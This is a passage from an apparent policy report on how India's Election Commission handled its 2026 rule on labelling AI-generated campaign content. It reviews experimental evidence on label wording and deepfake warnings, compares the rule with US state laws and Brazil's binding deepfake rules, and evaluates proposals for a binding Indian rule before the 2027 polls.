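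Neither BOOM nor the Deepfakes Analysis Unit seems to have published a comparable total for the 2026 state elections. According to the World Economic Forum (2024), the unit runs a suspicious clip through several detection tools. If at least three indicate AI, it sends the clip to forensic specialists before publishing a report. This procedure is much more careful than a checklist, but it suits individual clips better than large counts because it is too slow for thousands of posts and the public decides which clips to submit.

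People also used older methods of deception. *Digital Faultlines*, a review of the West Bengal election by the fact-checking group DFRAC, describes people passing off incidents in Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Assam as events in West Bengal, and editing politicians' remarks from other states so that they appeared to be about Bengali voters. Genuine footage with a false caption needs no AI label, so such posts would not count as labelling failures.

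### A larger study of American candidates

Researchers in the United States have attempted the kind of large count that India lacks. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) compiled a list of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025. They collected text and images from the candidates' campaign websites, X accounts and emails, where these existed. They checked the text with Pangram, a commercial detector, and the images with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

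The detectors flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 104,600 images. The researchers then checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure from either the candidate or X. On the campaign websites, they found one statement that the site contained AI-made content.

They tested the image detector on 340 images from an earlier study, which had classed half of them as AI-generated. The detector's results differed from the earlier classification for 21.7% of the images. AI images that it missed made up 16.5%, and ordinary images that it flagged made up 5.2%. Since each kind made up half of the test, it missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about 10% of the ordinary ones.

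The detector flagged 6.1% of the candidates' images. With the 10% false-alarm rate from the test, it would have flagged more than that even if none of the images were AI, so the rate must have been lower on real campaign photographs. Many of the 505 flagged images could still be genuine pictures that needed no disclosure. The finding that candidates rarely disclose AI is probably right, because none of the 505 posts had a disclosure, but the number of candidates who failed to disclose it is much less certain.

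Gueorguieva and colleagues also examined the laws on AI in elections that 26 US states passed between 2019 and 2025. Twenty-four of these states require disclosure, and the other two, Texas and Minnesota, prohibit certain content. The researchers scored each candidate from 0 to 1 for the amount of AI in their material, then compared candidates in a state before and after its law took effect, allowing for changes that affected all states in the same year.

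The researchers found no clear difference across all offices. Federal candidates covered by a state law scored 0.035 lower (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.064), but candidates for state and city offices showed no detectable change. However, a simpler comparison in the same study found slightly more AI content in states that had laws. The researchers warn that these results don't show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

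The bigger problem for judging a labelling rule is that the score measures how much AI a campaign used, not how much of it the campaign labelled. A disclosure law could work perfectly without reducing AI use, so the study does not show whether such laws lead candidates to disclose more.

The American laws also differ from India's rule in ways that affect what an unlabelled image means.

| | Commission's October 2025 advisory | Typical US state law |
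|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recognised parties, candidates and campaign representatives | Anyone, including members of the public |
| What needs a label | Any synthetic or AI-altered image, audio or video used for campaigning | "Materially deceptive" AI content |
| When it applies | All elections, until further orders | Often only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote |
| Penalty | None of its own | Fines, damages or, in some states, prison |

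An AI-generated picture of a smiling crowd needs a label in Tamil Nadu but usually not in Texas. So most of the American candidates who disclosed nothing may have broken no law, but an Indian party that posts an unlabelled AI manifesto video has violated the advisory. The American study also left out video, the format of nearly all the disputed Indian cases.

### How compliance could be measured

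The first requirement is a complete list of the material the rule covers. For 2026, the list could have included every image, video and audio clip that recognised parties and candidates posted on their official accounts from 15 March to the end of polling. The Commission made this easier by telling candidates to list their social media accounts with their nomination papers. Meta's Ad Library could supply a second list, of paid advertisements, including those from pages that claim no party connection.

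Researchers would then need a random sample of posts from each party and state, saved soon after publication, before parties could delete embarrassing ones. At the 9% rate that Bellingcat found, 5,000 posts would include about 450 made with AI. If 5% of those had labels, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a widespread failure to label from occasional lapses, although comparisons between small parties would need more posts.

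The detector needs testing on similar material, including speech in Assamese, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil. Error rates like those in the American test could make a party's labelling look much worse than it was. Among 5,000 posts, 450 of them AI-generated, a detector that missed a third of the AI posts would find 300. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of the 4,550 genuine posts, it would add 455 false alarms. A party that had labelled every one of its AI posts would then appear to have labelled 300 out of 755, or about 40%. Researchers can avoid this by having trained people review the flagged posts, and by checking a random sample of the unflagged ones for AI content the detector missed.

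For each AI post, two people could separately record whether it had a label, whether the label covered at least 10% of the picture and, in a video, appeared at the top, and whether the party had named the maker. A single yes-or-no figure would not distinguish a party that ignored the rule from one whose labels were slightly too small.

Outsiders cannot measure compliance with the three-hour removal rule in the same way, because they can see when a post disappears but usually not when the party received notice. Only the Commission could publish a table of complaints showing the time of notice, the party, the alleged breach, the decision and the time of removal. Its total of more than 11,000 posts includes none of these details.

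Unlike researchers, the Commission can also demand the records that parties must keep of their AI material. It could compare one week's records from each party with that week's posts, which would reveal unlabelled AI material that detectors had missed, if the records were honest. Spending reports would be less useful. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 American candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, but the researchers' detectors flagged nothing from 48% of them, partly because many had bought software for tasks such as calling donors.

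## What experiments show about AI labels

The Commission introduced AI labels to keep voters informed about content that could influence their opinions and trust. Researchers have tested similar labels by showing some people a post with a label and others the same post without one. The results partly support the Commission, because labels make people somewhat less likely to believe a false AI image. But labels rarely cancel the image's influence, and they can distort how people judge other posts.

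Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how the Commission's labels affect Indian voters' beliefs. The closest is a 2023 study of how people in five countries, including India, understand the words on labels.

### What the three wordings tell a viewer

*Labeling AI-Generated Content*, an early paper on the subject, distinguishes the goal of telling viewers how content was made from the goal of making it less likely to deceive them. Researchers call labels with the first goal "process-based" and labels with the second "harm-based".

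The Commission's three labels ("AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" and "Synthetic Content") are all process-based, meaning they describe how the content was made. Voters can't learn from them whether the event happened or the claim is true, so a nostalgic avatar of a dead leader and a fabricated confession would carry the same label. This is hard to avoid when parties label their own posts, because no party will mark its own video "misleading". The Commission wants parties to delete misleading videos. A harm-based label would have to come from a platform, an official or a fact-checker.

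Whether content was made with AI is also a poor guide to whether it is deceptive. In 2024 Meta had to revise its "Made with AI" label after users complained that it appeared on photographs with trivial edits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*. Yet changing a single word in a genuine speech can mislead people badly.

Eastwood reports in *How should AI-generated content be labeled* that people in the five-country study associated "AI generated" with content made using AI, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI was involved. Indian readers therefore probably understand the plainest of the Commission's wordings as the Commission intends. Translations are riskier. MIT Sloan reports that Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, while English speakers associated it with automation. David Rand, one of the researchers,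 concluded that each country needs its own tests. Parties translating "Synthetic Content" into Assamese or Tamil have no such test to rely on.

"Digitally Enhanced" is probably the least informative wording. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI image, in most cases with a label. In the second experiment, a label calling the image "edited or digitally altered" scored 0.30 standard deviations lower than an "AI-Generated" label for explaining how the image was made, a difference researchers would usually place between small and medium. The researchers did not test "enhanced", but it is vaguer than "altered" and suggests an improvement.

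Some participants in that study missed the label at first because it was a small banner below the image. This is a point in favour of the ten per cent standard, but the evidence on size is indirect. *Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, describes a 2020 study of fact-checkers' warnings on headlines, in which a second experiment used larger warnings. These reduced belief in the headlines that carried them more than the warnings in the first experiment had, but they also increased belief in headlines without a warning. A larger label may therefore strengthen this side effect along with the benefit.

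### Belief in fake images

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran an experiment in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw twelve posts, mostly political, six of which contained AI images, and judged whether the events shown had happened. Wittenberg and colleagues instead asked participants whether they believed the post's main claim.

| Study | Label | Fall in belief, in standard deviations |
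|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | "AI-Generated" | 0.14 |
| Same | "Manipulated" | 0.27 |
| Same | "False" | 0.23 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | AI-generated and could mislead | 0.34 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "AI-generated" | 0.27 |
| Same | "Misleading" | 0.28 |

The American results suggest that a harm-based label works better, although the small difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. The German results show no advantage, but the "Misleading" label came with a line saying that the post contained AI media. Both German groups therefore learned that AI was involved, so the experiment is a weak test of the difference between the labels.

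Wording mattered more for sharing. In the first American experiment, the "Manipulated" and "False" labels reduced people's stated willingness to share the post, while the "AI-Generated" label had almost no effect. The Commission's wordings resemble the "AI-Generated" label. However, the experiment measured intentions about a single post, not actual sharing.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had an "AI-Generated" label and 82.1% of the time if it did not, a difference of 2.8 percentage points.

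### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested what happens when a deepfake comes with an explicit warning in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They ran three experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans and 223 people in Britain. In the first two, a fictional local official appears to admit taking a bribe, much like the fakes that worry Indian candidates. The second experiment compared several warnings, and participants explained their answers in their own words.

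| What participants saw | Thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, warning that this video was one | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 65.8% |
| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% |

Participants also rated the official's guilt from −3 to +3. The average was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 for the inaudible confession. The warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect, but the remainder could still damage a candidate. In the third experiment, which used a different video, half of the people who accepted that the video was a deepfake still relied on it to conclude that the woman shown was guilty.

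The groups in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people each, so the percentages are rough. Participants also knew very little about the man, who was fictional, and some may have treated the video as a clue in a story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this could explain part of the result.

A larger experiment had similar results. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed people in Britain a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants. A deepfake warning clearly reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who received it still thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video did.

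The fake was more convincing when the witness had an Indian accent than when she had a British one, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that British viewers may find it harder to notice flaws in an AI voice with a less familiar accent. If that is right, a voice clone could be especially convincing to Indian voters who don't share the speaker's accent, but testing this would require an experiment in India.

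The warnings in these studies were much stronger than the Commission's labels. Spearing and colleagues told viewers that the video was probably a deepfake and its content "likely to be false", and kept the warning on screen for at least five seconds. A band reading "Digitally Enhanced" conveys neither point. Even strong corrections may leave some harm. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks did not fully restore the support politicians had lost because of deepfakes.

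### Persuasion without deception

Labels seem to make less difference when campaigns use AI openly to persuade people, as many in India do. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

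The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the labeled group was about as persuaded as people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label might have had a small effect but almost certainly not a large one.

This is good evidence about calm, factual text on subjects that few people feel strongly about, but weaker evidence about an emotional video from a party that viewers already love or hate. The researchers also corrected factual errors in the messages and described the AI as an expert, which may have made the label reassuring. Other experiments have found that AI labels make messages less persuasive. In one study covered by *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, people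 found arguments less persuasive when researchers attributed them to AI instead of a human.

A party may therefore lose little persuasive power by labelling an ordinary promotional video, and the same may be true of openly artificial propaganda.

### The cost to a candidate who labels

AI labels can hurt the candidates who use them. Researchers at New York University showed more than 1,000 people political advertisements by fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer. People rated candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when the disclaimer appeared, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. They were also more likely to say they would flag or report the advertisement, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. News coverage of the study gives no effect sizes, so it is hard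 to say how many votes a candidate might lose by using a label.

Labels hurt attack advertisements most. Scott Babwah Brennen, who led the study, said that viewers rated the candidate under attack as more trustworthy than the one who made the advertisement. This could be useful to the Commission, because if every party had to label its AI attacks, some might decide not to make them.

A separate study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested two versions of a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate, one of which used AI to produce his voice and facial expressions. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, a disclaimer increased mistrust even when it appeared on the version made without AI. Consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers are harmful. The disclaimer also described the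 advertisement as manipulated, a word people associate with deception, so "AI-Generated" might hurt a candidate less.

These results give parties a reason to leave labels off. A party that labels its content risks its candidate's reputation, while in the 2026 elections a party that ignored the rule faced no known penalty. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under European law, reports that some researchers have found lower engagement with labelled posts, which could also discourage disclosure. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) uses signalling theory to argue that labels people apply to their own content are only as reliable as the enforcement behind them. As one would expect, monitors in India found low compliance.

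### What happens to unlabelled posts

When some posts carry a warning, people may assume that the others have passed a check. Psychologists call this the "implied truth" effect, or "implied authenticity" when it concerns AI labels. In the German experiment, people who had seen labels on some AI images rated unlabelled images 0.057 standard deviations more authentic, about a fifth of the label's direct effect. The increase was clearer for genuine photographs than for unlabelled AI images. That difference would make the effect less worrying, but the study was too small to confirm it.

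*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images again made unlabelled content look more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants who saw labels were more likely than those who saw none to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have used the labels as a shortcut, assuming that a claim was false if its image was labelled as AI and true if it wasn't.

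This side effect is a particular problem in India, where fact-checkers in 2024 dealt with far more old or unrelated footage than AI content. *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), a study of public WhatsApp groups before the 2019 general election, found that around 13% of shared images were known misinformation. Most of these were photographs taken out of context, photoshopped pictures or memes. Voters used to seeing labels on fakes may trust an unlabelled real photograph with a false caption a little more.

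The effect was probably small in the 2026 campaigns because voters saw too few labels to infer much from a missing one. It could grow as compliance improves, at least until nearly all AI-generated content is labelled.

### Genuine recordings and the liar's dividend

A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, as BJP leaders did with the video of Dinesh Yadav in 2024. Researchers call the benefit of such a denial the "liar's dividend". Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment suggests how it might work. When they wrongly flagged the real confession as a deepfake, the share of people who thought the official was guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the third experiment, it fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

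General warnings can also help a guilty politician. In the second experiment, telling people that deepfakes exist lowered the real official's guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49, even though it did not convince them that the video was fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% suspected the deepfake and no other video, and nearly half suspected more than one.

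People doubt real pictures even when no politician prompts them to. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image, and many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Labelling the AI image did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the pictures came from.

None of these studies tests whether a rule like the Commission's makes false denials more believable. A party that accurately labels its own AI videos doesn't cast doubt on anyone's genuine recording. But as long as parties routinely post AI content without labels, a politician can plausibly claim that a damaging clip is another unlabelled fake. Near-universal labelling would weaken that excuse, but it would also make a deliberate, unlabelled deepfake look more authentic.

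### The best case for labels

Labels work best when the aim is to inform people. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, participants watched labelled real and fake videos of Joe Biden and later correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfake statements and 84.2% of the real ones. Because the real videos were labelled too, viewers did not have to guess what a missing label meant. Viewers need to remember that a statement is fake to discount it, but it may still influence them.

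People also want AI labels. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. The New York University researchers found that supporters of both major American parties preferred a disclaimer whenever an advertisement used AI, even if the use was harmless. Voters may reasonably want to know how a campaign made its video, even if the answer doesn't change their minds.

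Small effects can also matter in an election. If 100,000 people judged a false post and a label prevented three mistakes in every hundred, 3,000 fewer would believe it. That is more than the winning margin in many close assembly contests, though few of those people would change their vote over one post. Adding a label costs almost nothing, so even a modest benefit may justify it.

The evidence gives less support to the Commission's hopes about trust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a study of the British public, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects. Two of the other studies found that labels also make people doubt true claims. If this holds, labels may make voters more suspicious as well as better informed.

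### Short videos forwarded on WhatsApp

The finding most likely to carry over to WhatsApp is that a vivid fake keeps some influence after a warning, because this effect depends on the viewer's memory, not the platform. The benefits of labels are less certain to carry over. Participants saw the label with the post or just before it, and researchers often excluded people who failed an attention check, so the participants were more attentive than someone scrolling through a family group.

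A label also has to stay attached when people share the content. A tag that Instagram displays beside a video is not part of the picture, so it can disappear when someone downloads the file and sends it on. Captions and metadata can be lost in the same way. A band inside the picture is more durable, so the ten per cent standard suits WhatsApp better than the rule on naming the maker.

Trust in the sender also differs. Höltervennhoff and Pawelczyk's teams blurred the account names, but a WhatsApp video often comes from a relative or neighbour, whose opinion may count for more than a label. The implied truth effect may be weaker on WhatsApp, because people who rarely see labels have no reason to expect them.

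Many harmful videos will be unlabeled from the start. Chowdhury (2025) describes an AI video that spread through WhatsApp groups in northern India after a car explosion killed 15 people in Delhi on 10 November 2025. The video had no watermark or disclosure and showed Muslim men dressed as doctors, supposedly preparing poison to kill Hindus.

The largest gap in these experiments is audio. They tested written labels on text, images and video, not a spoken notice at the start of a recording. They give little basis for predicting how well the Commission's audio labels would work on voice clones, the most common kind of AI fake in BOOM's 2024 election sample.

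## May to December 2026: proposals for a binding rule and preparations for the 2027 polls

After the count on 4 May 2026, the Commission held conferences for about 800 media officers, where speakers warned about deepfakes. It does not seem to have issued a new advisory on AI or published a breakdown of the 11,000 posts it had acted on. Tushar Panchal, a political consultant, proposed a binding rule with penalties, partly modelled on Brazil's. Brazil voted under its rules in October. Five Indian states vote early in 2027.

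### Conferences for media officers

Officials and outside experts met in New Delhi on 3 and 4 June. In *International Conference on Regulating Media Campaigns* (2026), the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, describes sessions on synthetic media, fact-checking and platform governance. Over 480 people attended, according to a press note on the website of the Chief Electoral Officer, Lakshadweep. The organisers wanted to collect good practice for election bodies around the world, so the result would be guidance rather than a rule for Indian parties.

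The Commission then held three one-day conferences for its media and communication officers. More than 350 officials from all 36 states and union territories attended the first, on 12 June, according to The Statesman's *ECI urges fact-based timely communication at national conference of media officers*. News On AIR's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar discusses communication strategies with media officers* (2026) reported that officers from the places that had just voted shared their experience at that conference. *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* reported more than 260 attendees on 3 July, and about 200 officers attended on 8 July.

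Election Commissioner Vivek Joshi spoke about deepfakes at both July conferences. The Commission's press note on the later conference, *ECI holds Third One-Day Conference for Media and Communication Officers* (2026), reports him saying that "motivated actors" spread deepfakes and misleading synthetic content to erode trust in institutions. He urged officers to use the Commission's rules and guidelines to counter this content. The practical sessions dealt with press notes, misinformation and young voters. The note lists no session on checking parties' labels, although a talk on media law may have covered the October 2025 advisory.

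Joshi's warning fits a forged announcement about polling dates, but it fits much less well with the most common breach monitors found in the spring, a party posting an AI video without a label. Emphasizing trust in institutions is also risky, because police in Kerala used similar reasoning in March to seek the removal of accurate posts about the Commission's own mistake.

### A consultant's diagnosis

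Panchal published his proposals in the Indian Journal of Electoral Studies (2026), a new journal that has two independent experts review each article. He runs WarRoom Strategies, a consultancy that advises parties and politicians. He discloses that the firm has produced synthetic or AI-assisted campaign material, and that some of his proposals would regulate his own industry.

Panchal identifies five gaps. The labelling rule is advisory. The Commission relies on outsiders to detect synthetic content, so it cannot easily produce its own evidence that a party broke the rule. The three-hour removal deadline is long for a viral video, and rules that start with the election schedule miss material posted months before. The silence period predates social media. Finally, the Commission publishes no data on synthetic content, although it has published statistics on voting since 1952. He considers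 this last gap the most serious, because without data nobody can tell whether the rules work.

His legal argument is stronger than his account of the numbers. He writes that a substantial proportion of the 11,000 posts involved misleading or AI-generated content, but the Commission gave no such breakdown. He also relies on the Assam study and The Quint's 19 videos, though he accepts that they can't show how common AI content was.

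### Brazil's binding rules

Panchal calls Brazil the closest comparison to India. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) both writes campaign rules and judges cases under them. ORF America's *Brazil’s Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test* notes that the court built its AI rules without a national AI law, much as the Commission did. In July, the TSE took part in a Commission event on AI and deepfakes (TSE, 2026).

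In Brazil, a 2024 resolution bans all deepfakes in campaigns, even if the person shown has consented, according to a lawyer interviewed in Correio Braziliense (2026). On 2 March 2026, the Electoral Court added a ban on altered images and voices of candidates in the period around the vote, as Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*.

| | India | Brazil |
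|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule | The Commission, by advisory | The electoral court, by resolution |
| Deepfakes of politicians | Banned if unlawful or misleading | Banned in campaigns, even with consent |
| Other AI content | Needs a label covering 10% | Needs a label |
| Days around the vote | No special rule for AI | No new altered content from 72 hours before to 24 hours after |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of party recognition, in theory | Loss of candidacy or office |

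In July, the party convention of Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a leading presidential candidate, showed an AI-generated version of his imprisoned father, former President Jair Bolsonaro, endorsing him. On 1 September, Brazil's electoral court voted 4–3 not to punish the senator under the ban, reasoning that the video was for a private event before his official candidacy, according to AP's *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026). India's Model Code has a similar gap before it takes effect.

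In a separate 5–2 vote two weeks after official campaigning began, the judges defined a deepfake as realistic synthetic content that creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or speech of any person, "living, deceased or fictional". Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that day that more than 50 pending cases could depend on the ruling. Brazil's binding rule therefore did not prevent the kind of arguments about definitions that the Commission's advisories invite.

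Brazil has the advantage that its electoral courts decide those arguments during the campaign, while an Indian candidate usually has to wait until after the result to bring an election case. On 14 August the TSE (2026) unanimously confirmed an interim order under its AI transparency rules. Researchers counted 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356% rise in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*. The TSE also agreed with ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, on a list of "forbidden voices" belonging to candidates and election authorities (TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026)). The Commission could quickly make a similar agreement, but it would not stop anyone who used another company's tool.

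Compliance in Brazil was still poor. The fact-checking agency Lupa counted 1,423 AI-made election posts between 16 August and 24 October, 54% of them without a label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). In India, Bellingcat found no label on 93 of 98 AI posts from parties. The two groups collected different kinds of posts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that labelling was much more common in Brazil, perhaps partly because of the penalties.

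Penalties have not removed deception in Brazil either. Capoccia (2026) writes in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* that both sides used deepfakes of journalists and AI avatars posing as analysts. Evidence can be hard to obtain. During the 2024 municipal elections, when the ban was new, researchers could not get the original material in 20% of the cases they examined (DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024)). Legal experts cited by The Rio Times (2026) complained that the law was unclear on private messages and that fines were too low to deter abuse.

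No candidate appears to have lost their registration over a deepfake in 2026. Bolsonaro reached the runoff on 25 October and lost to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 48.21% to 51.79% (Morales, 2026, *Lula Vows to Regulate Social Media Giants*). Disqualifying someone with that much support over one video would have been extraordinary. The Commission would have the same difficulty taking away a major party's symbol.

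Fines are easier to use. Just before the runoff, the court barred two politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from publishing false posts until the vote, with a fine of about US$20,000 per post (Morales (2026), in *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote*). The fine gives them a clear reason to comply, but an order covering future posts may also deter true ones. The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) examined another risk, the reversal of the burden of proof in cases about irregular synthetic content. Someone who publishes a genuine leak could then have to prove that it is real.

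In his victory speech, Lula accused the platforms of trying to steer the result and promised to regulate them (Dias, 2026, *Lula's Win Signals Fight to Regulate Social Media Will Escalate in Brazil*). So Brazil has detailed rules for candidates but has not settled what platforms should do.

### A binding rule under Article 19

Any Indian version has to satisfy Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution, which guarantees citizens freedom of speech. The state may restrict that freedom only through a law that is reasonable and serves a listed purpose, such as preventing defamation, public disorder or incitement to an offence. The list does not include accuracy or fair elections. Parliament could justify penalising a fabricated bribery confession as preventing defamation, but it would struggle to justify banning a flattering avatar of a dead leader. Labels are easier to defend because the Supreme Court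 derived voters' right to know about candidates from the same provision.

Panchal proposes putting the ten per cent standard into a permanent instrument, along with a ban on synthetic depictions that could mislead voters about their authenticity. He would also give people a quick way to challenge removals. His ban is much narrower than Brazil's because it would protect satire, parody and disclosed synthetic content. Under his proposal, the Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam could have kept its AI video of C.N. Annadurai online with a proper label, whereas Brazil's rule would probably have prohibited it.

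He suggests either new rules under the Conduct of Elections Rules 1961 or a standing order from the Commission under Article 324. The central government makes the 1961 rules after consulting the Commission. The government used this procedure in December 2024 to restrict access to polling footage, so opposition parties would have reason to distrust it. A standing order would not involve the government, but it would have the same legal limits as the October advisory.

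Panchal's proposed penalties also leave out the most useful one, a fixed fine for each unlabelled post. They range from censure under the Model Code to a "reference" under section 123, the provision on corrupt practices. The Commission can already censure a party, and only a candidate or voter can bring the election petition that section 123 requires. An Act of Parliament would be the safest basis for a fine.

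Parliament has not passed a binding rule on AI-generated election content. In December 2025, Shrikant Shinde, an MP from the BJP-allied Shiv Sena, introduced a private member's bill on deepfakes that would require the consent of the people depicted and penalise malicious use. Such bills almost never pass without government support, and Parliament last enacted one in 1970. The consent requirement would suit celebrities better than election campaigns, because politicians would not agree to hostile caricatures of themselves. The government has so far preferred to amend the IT Rules, which it can do without a vote in Parliament.

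### A technical unit and advance certification

Panchal wants the Commission to have a permanent Electoral Technology Directorate. Its staff would examine suspected fakes, support state officials and media certification committees, and maintain a store of authenticated campaign material. If a clip of a candidate's speech looked suspicious, they could compare it with the original within minutes. The store would not help with a supposed secret recording, which has no official original.

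The unit would not restrict anyone's speech, but officials would act on its findings. Panchal would have it publish its standards so that it didn't become a secret judge of truth. It should also publish its reasons in each case, including how confident it is, and let the person who posted the clip reply. Outside experts would have to handle clips about the Commission, since its own employees would be unlikely to judge a video mocking their boss impartially.

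His most controversial idea is to require parties and candidates to submit AI campaign material for approval before publishing it. Each approved item would carry a certificate number in its metadata. Officials would no longer have to rely on parties to label their own content honestly, and an item without a number would immediately be suspect.

The obvious objection is that requiring approval is prior restraint, meaning the state stops speech before anyone hears it instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. An official who dislikes an attack video could delay approving it. Delhi High Court judges made much the same point in May 2024.

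Panchal accepts the objection and limits the proposal to paid or amplified material from parties and candidates, with strict deadlines and a fast appeal. If the Commission can't guarantee those limits, he would drop the idea and rely on disclosure. The concession is sensible, but it leaves little of the original proposal, because paid political advertisements on television and social media already need approval. The proposal would add a check for the AI label and the certificate number. It would not cover ordinary posts, which include nearly all the party videos that monitors criticised in 2026.

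Having the committees check labels only on the advertisements they already review would achieve most of the benefit, without requiring them to judge the message or adding to the delay. Panchal also warns that certification could encourage politicians to dismiss genuine recordings for lacking a certificate. Leaked recordings would never have one, so the Commission would need to say clearly that a missing certificate does not show whether a recording is authentic.

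### The silence period

The proposal to extend section 126 to social media is older than the Commission's concern with AI. A committee under Umesh Sinha, then Senior Deputy Election Commissioner, reported on 10 January 2019. It recommended applying the 48-hour silence period to print, digital and social media, and setting up a system to notify platforms of content to remove.

The Commission obtained part of this without legislation. In March 2019 the large platforms signed a voluntary code, agreeing to act within three hours on breaches of section 126 that the Commission reported. Parliament never amended the section, so the Commission still relies on its own broad reading of it.

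Panchal now proposes banning the publication and paid promotion of "new political content" during the 48 hours. He says this follows Brazil's example, but Brazil's blackout concerns altered content, and his wording covers much more. Under such a ban, the West Bengal minister Bratya Basu could not have posted a denial of the cash video that appeared on the eve of voting. A voter discussing the video with friends online might also have broken the law.

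He recognises the danger and cites the Sinha committee's distinction between asking for votes and discussing politics. A law based on that distinction would need to state it explicitly. Parliament could instead ban only new, realistic synthetic content showing candidates, with an exception for people exposing a fake. That would be easier to justify as a reasonable restriction, since campaigns could still make their case with real footage and voters have little time to check a new video before they vote.

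Voting in phases complicates even the narrower ban. Uttar Pradesh voted in seven phases in 2022. If each phase brought a 48-hour statewide ban, the bans would add up to 14 days within about four weeks. If each ban covered only the constituencies about to vote, voters there would still be able to see videos posted lawfully elsewhere. It would probably be better to ban new fakes of a candidate only during the silence period in that candidate's constituency, and to ban new fakes of statewide leaders throughout.

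### A report after each election

Panchal's simplest proposal is for the Commission to publish a technology report after every general and state election, covering complaints, removals, platforms' response times and the share of AI content that was labelled. The Commission needs no new powers to do this. It could start with the spring elections, if officials kept adequate records of the posts they acted on.

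He writes that this is the only proposal that would not harm free expression. That is nearly true, but a report that counted only removals could encourage officials to remove more. The report should also count the posts that officials or courts restored, such as the interview with V.D. Satheesan in Kerala, and the complaints that officials rejected. Those figures would also help Parliament decide whether it needs to create a fine, because the Commission has never tried publicly naming parties that leave labels off.

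### The seven elections of 2027

Goa, Manipur, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand are due to vote early in 2027, and Gujarat and Himachal Pradesh later in the year. Uttar Pradesh is India's most populous state, so the labelling rule will be tested on a much larger scale there than in any of the five 2026 elections.

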